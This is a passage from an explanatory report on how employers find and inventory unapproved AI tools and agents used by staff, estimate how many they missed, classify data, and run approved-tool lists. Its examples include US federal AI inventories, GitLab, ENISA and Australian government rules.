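| Staff survey | Tools on personal phones and home computers, and why people use them | Tools people forget, don't recognise as AI or won't admit to using |
| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff claim back | Free accounts, and subscriptions staff pay for themselves |
| Login records | Services that staff enter with a work account, and apps they have connected to it | Personal accounts |
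| Network logs | Connections to known AI services from the company network | Phones on mobile data, laptops elsewhere, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Software on company devices | Installed programs and browser extensions | Chatbots in an ordinary browser tab, and scripts with no installer |
| Review of licensed products | AI features in software the employer already pays for | Anything staff obtained themselves, and whether anyone uses the features |

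A survey is the only one of these sources that covers free accounts on personal phones, but it depends on honest answers. In the survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A promise not to punish anyone won't reassure people who are afraid of looking lazy or replaceable.

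Anonymity should help more, but then the employer won't know whom to ask about a tool. An employer could run an anonymous survey to learn which tools are in use, then ask for volunteers to register them.

Software that searches network logs can recognise only the services in its catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 apps. Logs also don't identify the program that made each connection, so traffic from an approved application and an employee's own script may look the same if both use the same AI supplier.

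Employers can easily forget to review the products they license, and Butler notes that network monitoring can miss AI inside approved platforms. The IRS, the US tax authority, had a similar problem with contractors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found contracted AI tools missing from the IRS's inventory. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the agency, used AI.

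Searching contracts for AI-related words could miss some of the tools the IRS uses. Its procurement staff pointed out that a contract usually describes the result the agency wants, not the technology behind it. Asking suppliers directly is probably more reliable, and the White House budget office has told agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate.

### What to record about each tool

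The name of a tool says little about its risks, because one team may use it on public web pages and another on medical records. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Claude |
| Version | Desktop app, as of 9 November 2026 |
| Account type | Consumer account (Pro), claimed on expenses |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Purpose | Drafting replies to complaints |
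| Information used | Customers' names, order histories and complaints |
| Connections to other systems | Can read the team's shared mailbox |
| Review date | 1 February 2027 |

This entry shows a problem, which is that customer data is going to a supplier under consumer terms. If attackers broke into the supplier, the security team would also know from the entry to disconnect the mailbox. The version matters because an update can turn a program that only answered questions into one that acts on files. Recording the owner as a job title keeps the entry useful after the person in that job resigns.

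A second team that uses Claude for something else should have its own entry, though people disagree about what counts as a separate use. The IRS built an AI model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for ordinary audits. The IRS listed all of this as one use because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks and benefits could differ in each unit.

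### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose an employer finds 40 tools through a survey and 50 in network logs, with 25 appearing in both. It then knows of 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 distinct tools. It can use the overlap to estimate how many it has missed through capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

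Here, the survey found 25 of the 50 tools in the logs, which is half. If it also found half of all the tools in use, then the 40 tools it found are half of the total:

total = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80

About 15 tools remain undetected. Chance affects the estimate because the numbers are small, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 67 to 92 tools in total.

The method assumes that a tool in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Popular tools break this assumption. If half the company uses ChatGPT, it will appear in both the survey and the logs. This makes the overlap larger, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

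The error can be large. For example, staff might use 140 tools, of which 20 are so popular that they all appear in both the survey and the logs. Of the other 120, one in six (20 tools) appear in the survey and one in four (30 tools) appear in the logs. If the two sources are independent for these less popular tools, 5 of them appear in both. The totals are again 40, 50 and 25, so the formula still gives 80, but the two sources have missed 75 tools rather than the 15 that the formula implies.

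Mistakes in merging the lists have the opposite effect. If the employer misses five tools that appear in both lists under different names, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 100. Sources that cover different places, such as phones and the office network, also tend to overlap less. But an employer that has merged its lists carefully can sensibly treat 80 as a rough minimum.

Expense claims, a third source, provide a check on the estimate of 80. If the estimate is right, about one in five of the tools in the claims should be new to the employer. If half are new, the estimate is probably too low and the employer has many more tools to find.

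### Detecting agents on company computers

Agents are harder to find than chatbots, partly because an employee can write one in a few dozen lines of code, which never appear in a list of installed programs. In November 2026 Canale and Soulis published a test of how well software can detect unapproved agents on Windows computers.

They divided agents and related software into nine classes:

- coding agents that run from a command line
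- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI assistants inside other code editors
- programs that run models on the computer itself
- AI browsers and browser extensions
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting software, such as the small servers that connect agents to other tools

They also identified six kinds of evidence: a program's identity, the commands it is running, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and traces of past use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left all six on the test computer. A short homemade agent left only a connection to an AI supplier and the commands it was running.

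Agent Detector looks for programs that both connect to an AI supplier and run commands. Neither sign alone is enough to identify an agent, because a simple chat program also connects to an AI supplier, and ordinary software installers also run commands while connected to the internet. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or documents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge and leaves the agent running.

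Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop with 12 simulated agents, three other pieces of AI software and nine harmless tasks, and ran the whole set five times. Three of the harmless tasks were "behavioural twins", which ran the same script as an agent but connected to a service unrelated to AI. For comparison, they tried two rules based only on a program's behaviour, not on which service it connected to.

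| Method | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule for script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

These figures reflect what each method did in most of the five runs. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins, so an employer relying on them would have had security staff investigate many innocent programmers.

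Agent Detector's perfect score makes it look more reliable than it is, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and it detected 11 when they repeated the test with administrator rights. They had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. With only 12 agents tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74% even under these favourable conditions.

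Timing is a bigger problem, because the program normally scans once an hour, whereas the test scans began seconds after each agent started. Canale and Soulis also ran 40 scans at random moments on an agent that connected only now and then, and detected it in 15 of them.

This is less of a problem for an inventory, because a single detection is enough to add the agent to the list. If each hourly scan had the same independent chance of success, eight scans would find the agent about 98% of the time. But an agent that runs for a few seconds will usually finish between scans. Some AI suppliers also share network addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can recognise a connection to these suppliers for only the first one to five minutes.

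Somebody also has to maintain the program's catalogue of 39 tools and 184 AI service addresses. With an earlier version of the catalogue, the program reported leftovers from a GitHub product that wasn't installed, because another product had started using the same folder. Canale and Soulis propose a field study that would show how many false alarms the program raises among real staff.

### The US government's inventories

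US federal agencies publish the largest set of AI inventories that outsiders can check. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

Agencies had to report planned, trial, active and recently retired uses of AI, whether the AI was built in-house, bought or part of another product. They could report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents and writing code, because OMB thought it impracticable to list them all separately. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has one list of individual uses and one of common uses. OMB's form has up to 23 fields for each individually listed use, plus nine more if the use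 is already running and is "high-impact", which broadly means that the AI is the main basis for an important decision.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives this as a 105% increase over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. The percentages differ because the first is based on an initial 2024 total of 1,757 and the second on an updated total, reported by FedScoop, of 2,133.

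Even the smaller increase overstates how much AI use grew. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, over a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had changed what it reported but had made no major change in what it did. Duplicates can also inflate the totals. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, found that the Energy Department had listed one AI word processor three times in 2024.

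Officials report their own projects for these inventories, so an employee's secret ChatGPT account is unlikely to appear. They are better evidence of how hard it is to keep accurate records even when most people have nothing to hide. In an earlier audit, GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 agencies and told 15 of them to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Brookings found that in the 2025 inventories, over 85% of the high-impact uses already running lacked some of the required information about risks.

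The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, published no AI inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general then found a pilot programme missing from it. The programme looked for fraud in pandemic loans. An inventory most needs to include uses like this, because an error could lead to a false accusation. GAO recommended that the agency define who is responsible for the inventory.

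### Records that go stale

The IRS had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025, and GAO found problems with 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth of the entries left out whether the use was active or what stage it had reached.

The IRS used to check entries for quality, but suspended the checks in early 2025 after its AI governance team lost over three-quarters of its staff. The team then accepted entries with little more than a name and a contact, because it preferred a partial record to none. Departures elsewhere made it harder for the remaining staff to tell whether a project was active, paused or cancelled.

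The IRS's poor records led to a bad audit and may also have led to duplicated work. Two of its units built similar AI tools to analyse the same tax form. Officials behind the newer one said they might have avoided the work if they had known about the other sooner.

IRS policy requires an update at least once a year and whenever something important changes. Chatbots and agents can change a lot in a year, so an employer could also review an entry when the owner leaves, the contract comes up for renewal or the supplier adds a way to connect the tool to other systems. OMB's practice of listing a retired use for one more year is worth copying, because a tool that disappears from the list may have been retired or may only have lost its owner.

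### Fear of punishment and limits on monitoring

Monitoring is only a partial substitute for a survey that few employees answer. It can find some tools that people won't admit to using, but it is hard to tell from logs why they use them, and staff who fear punishment may switch to their own phones.

The law may also limit monitoring, and the limits vary widely between countries. American employers faced few legal obstacles in the early 2000s. Canale and Soulis explain that an employer in the European Union needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is rarely a valid basis because employees aren't free to refuse. The employer must tell staff about the monitoring and collect no more data than it needs. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to staff, the employer must also assess its effect on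 their rights.

Even a record of tool names can reveal a lot about a person. If software records every hour whether an employee's agent is running, the employer gets a timeline of that employee's working day.

French law also prohibits an employer from collecting personal information about employees with a device it hasn't told them about. Employers with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing a way to monitor employees' activity. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive.

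An employer in France therefore can't search all its employees' laptops for AI tools without telling them first. It could start by reviewing the products it licenses, which requires no information about individuals, and later count network connections by tool rather than by person.

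## Matching information to approved tools

Once an employer has an inventory of uses, it has to decide which to allow. Many employers base their rules on how sensitive the information is and where it would go.

### Four classes of information

Information classification sorts information by the harm its disclosure would cause and sets handling rules for each class. *AC Generative AI Guidelines for Institutional Use* (2024), from Algonquin College in Canada, lists four classes: public, internal, confidential and restricted. Other employers use different names for much the same classes.

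Public information is anything the employer has published or would happily publish. Internal information, such as a staff rota, would cause little trouble if it got out. Confidential information could do serious harm to the employer or somebody else, and usually includes contracts, unpublished accounts and personnel files. Restricted information, such as medical records or the password to a customer database, could do extreme harm or is subject to special legal controls.

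GitLab, an American software company, uses colours instead, from green for public information to red for the most sensitive. Red covers the private data that customers keep on GitLab's platform. The company warns that a leak of red data could, in the worst case, cause "a business extinction event".

*Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes classification in five steps. An organisation writes a policy, finds its documents and databases, chooses a class for each, attaches a label, and watches for changes that require a new label. GitLab encourages its staff to label data but doesn't require it, so staff often have to work out the class themselves. They can use an internal index of data types and ask questions in a chat channel.

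### Which class may go into which tool

Employers can then decide which classes each kind of tool may receive. Besides consumer and enterprise accounts, some organisations run a model on computers they control, so the text doesn't go to an AI supplier. The University of Saskatchewan compares classes and tools in this way in the University of Saskatchewan's *Data Handling Guidelines for AI*. A reasonable starting point for an ordinary employer might be:

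| Class | Consumer account | Enterprise account | System the organisation runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | No | Yes, if the employer has approved the tool for this class | Yes, for staff who already have access to the information |
| Restricted | No | No, unless a specialist approves the particular use | Only for approved uses and named staff |

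The consumer column is strict because of the terms on consumer accounts. Real employers differ most on the restricted row. Southern Methodist University in Texas allows most restricted data in its enterprise version of Microsoft's Copilot but not in ChatGPT, according to SMU's *Using AI Tools with University Data*. According to GitLab's *AI tool selection*, the company allows red data only in its own AI product, Duo, and in a few support tools, most of them built around Duo.

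Running the system in-house doesn't make it safe for everything, because it can still show staff information about their colleagues that they shouldn't see.

### Three requests

A worker can use any AI tool to translate a press release that the company has already published, because the text is public. Palo Alto University's *AI Usage by Data Classification* gives press releases as an example of what staff may put into public AI tools. However, a draft release announcing a merger is confidential or restricted until publication, and should not go into a consumer account before then.

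A second worker wants a summary of a client contract. The contract is confidential, so the worker can use an enterprise account if the employer has approved it for confidential information. The worker also has to check whether the contract restricts sharing, because the employer's classification can't override a promise to the client. If the question is about a single clause, the worker can paste in only that clause, without the names and prices.

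Employers disagree about whether contract information can go into AI tools. GitLab classifies its customer contracts as orange, the class below red, and allows orange data in the Claude and Gemini accounts it provides. The EU's cybersecurity agency treats information from its contracts as sensitive and does not allow it in outside models (ENISA, 2026).

A third worker wants help with a bug in unreleased source code, as a Samsung engineer did in 2023. GitLab classes its intellectual property as orange, so its engineers could use an approved enterprise account. A chipmaker whose code would help a competitor build the same product might class that code as restricted and allow only a system the company runs itself.

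The worker also has to check what else is in the file. Programmers sometimes leave passwords in code, and GitLab gives a password the same class as the data it protects. An orange file that contains a password to a customer database therefore becomes a red file.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

Harmless facts can become sensitive when somebody combines them. GitLab classifies an employee's name as yellow, its second-lowest class, but raises this to orange when the name appears with the dates and site of a work trip, because revealing where the employee will be could put them in danger. A worker could paste a list of names into a chat on Monday and an itinerary on Tuesday, and neither would look like a problem. Software that checks each prompt separately would probably miss the combination too.

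Agents cause a different problem because they can open files that the user never chose and so had no chance to classify. A manager might type "prepare me for tomorrow's meeting", which contains nothing sensitive, and the agent might then open a disciplinary file that mentions an attendee.

An employer can deal with this by classifying the agent according to everything it can reach. GitLab classifies its systems this way, giving each one the highest class of any data it holds. Applied strictly, the rule would classify an agent with access to a whole shared drive as restricted, since the drive almost certainly contains a restricted file. The employer then has to approve the agent for restricted information or, more sensibly, limit what it can open. One GitLab support tool handles red data on the employee's laptop, but staff may send only orange data through the tool's connection to a company-wide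 search service.

A tool's output can also reach the wrong people. GitLab warns its staff that notebooks in NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents, don't inherit the sharing permissions of the files in them. Sharing a notebook may therefore expose a file's contents to someone who doesn't have permission to open the file.

Most organisations also start with a large backlog of unlabelled material. *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research that 80–90% of organisations' data is unstructured, such as documents, emails and videos rather than database fields. Organisations may not know where all of it is or how sensitive it is.

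Software can help with the labelling. Newhouse and colleagues ran several commercial products on the same 25,884 files, which they had filled with invented patient data, and one product labelled 12,431 of them as highly private. Their demonstration shows that software can label a large number of files, but it provides little evidence of how often the labels are right because they did not focus on checking for errors.

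### How a tool gets onto the list

An approved tool list tells staff which tools they may use, for which purposes and with which classes of information. Somebody normally has to ask for a tool to be added. ENISA wants each request for a new use to give the purpose, the data that will go in, the expected output, who will receive it, the tool and a risk assessment. A reviewer then has six main things to check:

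1. The need. If an approved tool already does the job, a second one adds risk for little benefit. GitLab generally refuses exceptions for business software in this situation.
2. Training on inputs. The contract should rule it out, and somebody should check the settings as well. The University of Chicago's *Approved and Restricted AI Tools* warns that Google may train on data from one of its Workspace services unless users opt out.
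3. Retention. The employer needs to know how long the supplier keeps prompts and files, and whether it deletes them when the contract ends.
4. Storage location. The country matters, and so does who controls the supplier. Australian agencies may offer only products from OpenAI, Anthropic or certified hosts, or ones that have had a foreign-ownership assessment, according to the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*.
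5. Access control. Staff should sign in with a work account that the employer can close when they leave.
6. Connections and agent permissions. Reading a calendar is much less dangerous than sending email or deleting files, so the reviewer should approve each permission separately.

Each entry on the list should name the product's edition. SMU tells staff that approval of an enterprise service doesn't cover the free version, and that approval of a platform doesn't cover every plug-in or agent connected to it. Approval for one kind of sensitive data may not extend to another. The University of Central Florida's IT department assesses tools separately for health records, payment card data and export-controlled research.

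The list also needs a default for tools that aren't on it. At SMU, staff may use most unlisted tools, but only with public data. ENISA requires approval first, although it lets people use free tools and personal accounts for research and learning. GitLab permits most free software for individual use but reserves the right to remove it later. SMU's default seems the most practical for chatbots, because a worker can try a new one on a published report without applying for approval.

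Every approval should have a renewal date because a supplier can add an agent or change its terms after the review. Intel's internet accounts similarly expired after six months. ENISA reviews its AI policy "bi-annually", which could mean twice a year or every two years, so writing down the actual date is safer.

### What slow review costs

Suppose staff send in 20 requests a month and the reviewers decide 12. The backlog grows by eight a month:

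(20 − 12) × 12 = 96

After a year, 96 requests are waiting. If the reviewers take them in order, someone who applies then will wait eight months for a decision (96 requests at 12 a month). Few people with a deadline next week will wait that long for a chatbot they can open for free, so the delay affects them much as a ban with no substitute would.

The reviewers would need to decide 20 requests a month to stop the backlog growing, and 36 a month to clear it within six months. Reducing the number of requests that need a full review is usually easier. If a standing rule settles nine of the 20 because they involve only public information or a low-risk use of an approved tool, the reviewers can handle the remaining 11.

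According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, the Australian Department of Finance has standing approvals for low-risk uses of AI, such as drafting emails with Copilot. Staff who want to use AI in ways these approvals don't cover must complete an impact assessment and register the use.

The Australian Department of Finance released a record of 34 uses active at the end of May 2026, all approved since mid-June 2025, an average of just under three a month. Five were approved in each of September and October, none in December, and one in each of March and April. The record omits application dates and refusals, so it doesn't show how long anyone waited or whether the slow months had fewer requests.

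A deadline for decisions helps only if missing it has a consequence. An employer could promise an answer within 30 days and send overdue requests to a named executive. It could also temporarily approve the tools in overdue requests for use with public information, but automatic approval for anything more sensitive would give reviewers an incentive to let the deadline pass.

### Two published rules compared

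Detailed rules from Australia's finance department and ENISA became public in spring 2026. The Australian rules came out under a freedom of information request, in versions dated March and April. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes which tools they allow for which data. ENISA adopted its policy in April and published a version for contractors and other outsiders.

| | Australian Department of Finance | ENISA |
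|---|---|---|
| Public tools such as ChatGPT | Allowed for non-sensitive information | Free tools and personal accounts allowed only for research and learning |
| Sensitive information | Only in the fully licensed Copilot, in "work mode", for a registered use | Only in models the European Commission runs internally |
| Permitted tasks | Low-risk uses, with people making all final decisions | Six listed kinds of use, and others on request |
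| Disclosing the use of AI | Required in some cases, such as when AI significantly influences a decision | Always required in ENISA's published and other official works |

The Australian department chooses the tool mainly by how the data is classified, whereas ENISA also restricts the tasks its staff may use AI for. They may use it to proofread a public report but not to draft significant parts of it, even if everything they type is already public. Restricting tasks protects the quality of the agency's work, which classifying data can't do.

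Staff in a hurry could misapply either set of rules. In Canberra, employees may use Copilot to process protected information in "work mode" but not in "web mode". Both modes come under the same licence, so employees have to notice which one is on. One part of ENISA's policy bars staff from putting sensitive information into any AI tool, but a later part allows it in the Commission's internal models. Staff who stop reading at the first part won't learn that they have an approved option.

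Two departments can correctly set different rules for the same product. The finance department bars sensitive information from Copilot Chat. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, however, has set up Copilot Chat in a cloud environment the department controls and has certified it for protected information, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. An employer that copies another's list of approved tools without copying their configuration may therefore approve a much less safe version.

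Government-wide guidance from October 2025 applies to both departments and limits public AI tools to ordinary official information. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* tells staff not to enter personal or security-classified information, and to assume that anything they enter could become public. *Managing access to public generative AI tools* suggests technical measures for agencies, such as blocking uploads or showing a warning page before the chatbot opens.

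### Whether approved tools replace consumer accounts

The most detailed measurements come from Netskope, a security company that sells software for monitoring and blocking AI tools. Its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* compared how people at organisations around the world signed in to generative AI over a year.

| Share of generative AI users | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Used a personal account | 78% | 47% |
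| Used an account the organisation managed | 25% | 62% |
| Used both | 4% | 9% |

These figures fit the view that approved tools draw people away from consumer accounts. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year, so the number of people using personal accounts probably rose by about 80%. For every 100 users at the start, 78 used a personal account. A year later, 141 out of 300 did (47%). This estimate is rough because it combines averages across different organisations.

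These figures don't show that the approved tools failed. If the share had stayed at 78%, 234 people would have been on personal accounts. But the approved tools may not explain the whole difference of 93, because many of the new users may have started only when their employer gave them an account.

Netskope regards the rise from 4% to 9% in people who use both personal and managed accounts as a sign that approved tools still lack convenience or features. Yet among people with a managed account, the share who also used a personal one barely changed, from 4 out of 25 (16%) to 9 out of 62 (about 15%). It is encouraging that most people with a managed account apparently didn't use a personal one as well, but this kind of monitoring misses chatbots on workers' own phones, and some of these people may never have had a personal account to give up.

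Violations of data rules grew more slowly than use. Netskope counted an average of 223 violations a month per organisation, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of prompts rose sixfold. Violations per prompt therefore fell by about two-thirds. Source code accounted for 42% of the violations and regulated data, such as health records, for 32%.

Netskope suspects that the slower growth in violations reflects poor detection, since half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI. Poor detection would explain a low count, but it would explain a falling rate only if AI use grew fastest where nobody was checking. People may also have sent more trivial prompts, and the move to managed accounts may have turned some violations into permitted use without changing what anyone typed.

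Netskope also credits blocking with keeping the number of tools down. It tracked more than 1,600 generative AI apps, up from 317, but the average organisation used only eight, up from six. Blocking may have helped, but most people don't want to use many chatbots anyway.

Later reports suggest that personal accounts remain common. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), written for the security company Akamai in August 2026, reported that nearly half of workplace AI conversations used them. That is close to Netskope's 47%, but Netskope counted people and Akamai counted conversations, so the figures don't show that the decline has stopped. According to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, a later Netskope report on Europe found that organisations were still moving towards managed tools. Akamai, like Netskope, sells controls for AI use.

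None of this evidence comes from a before-and-after test, in which an employer introduces an approved tool and measures how the same staff's use of personal accounts changes. The Danish survey shows that more people use chatbots where employers supply them, but not that they stopped using their personal accounts.

Staff at the Attorney-General's Department were excited about AI at first but could use it only with public data, and "it kind of just went out of favour", according to Antony Spence, who oversees the department's IT support and innovation. The department then approved two tools for protected information, and staff could use AI in their actual work. Spence gave no measurements and didn't say whether anyone had used a personal chatbot in the meantime. He was also speaking at a Google event about a set-up that includes a Google product. Still, his account suggests that a tool approved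 only for public information is a poor substitute for one that staff can use with their own files.

An employer could test this much as it could test a ban, by giving enterprise accounts to a randomly chosen half of its teams three months before the rest.

### Objections to approved lists

Staff will put some information in the wrong class, but many of these mistakes don't matter. If an enterprise tool is approved for both internal and confidential information, someone who confuses the two still uses a permitted tool. The dangerous mistakes are treating private information as public, which may lead staff to enter it into a consumer account, and treating restricted information as confidential. An employer can prevent many of the first kind by making the enterprise tool the easiest one to open, so that staff use it even for public information such as press releases. For the second kind, it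 can use data loss prevention software to scan for card numbers and patient records.

Approved tools can also fail to apply the rules. In January 2026 customers told Microsoft that Copilot Chat was processing emails labelled confidential, despite a policy meant to stop it. A coding error had exposed messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, nearly three weeks after the first reports. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to messages they couldn't already open.

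This is a good reason to test controls before relying on them. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot did not reveal the contents. Any employer could repeat that test monthly. Labels may also work differently across programs. Microsoft warns in its documentation that Copilot may be unable to use a labelled file in some Office programs but still have access to it in Teams, according to CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*.

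A fault in an enterprise tool is easier to handle than one in a personal account, because the employer can get a notice from the supplier, check its records and switch the tool off. Catching wrong answers requires a separate check. ENISA requires people to verify what AI produces and test any code it writes.

Lists also fall behind the products. The University of Chicago's list has entries reviewed in July 2026, but it still approves "ChatGPT 3.5" for public data based on a January 2025 review. It has separate entries for "claude.ai", "Claude Chat" and a Claude commercial account, which could easily confuse someone deciding whether to use Claude. The University of Guelph in Canada did not replace its November 2024 guidance until June 2026, when it added advice on agents (*Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline*, 2026).

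Spence recommends giving staff broad "guardrails" because strict rules on AI "age out too quickly". Guardrails last longer, but they leave more to each person's judgement, and a worker can't look up whether a particular tool is safe. An employer can combine guardrails with a list of approved tools by listing accounts rather than model versions and requiring a new review when a supplier adds a way to act on files. Routine model updates then don't require changes to the list, but new agents still need approval.

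The last objection, which is often correct, is that an approved list is itself a ban on everything else. GitLab prohibits ChatGPT and Copilot for normal work and can fire employees who break its rules. GitLab competes with Microsoft's GitHub, so protecting data may not be its only motive. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once advised public bodies to restrict generative AI by default and allow it only as an exception, in its *Cybersecurity Guidance on Generative AI for PSBs*. A department that followed this advice and approved nothing would, in practice, have banned generative AI completely. The NCSC now says it fully supports the use of AI across the public sector, in its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

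How closely a list of approved tools resembles the 2023 bans depends on which tools it includes and what staff may do with the others. At SMU, someone who prefers Gemini can still use it for public data and has Copilot for nearly everything else, so they have fairly little temptation to break the rules. An employer that approves one weak chatbot, leaves 96 requests waiting and forbids all other tools gives its staff almost as much reason to use forbidden tools on their phones as Samsung did.
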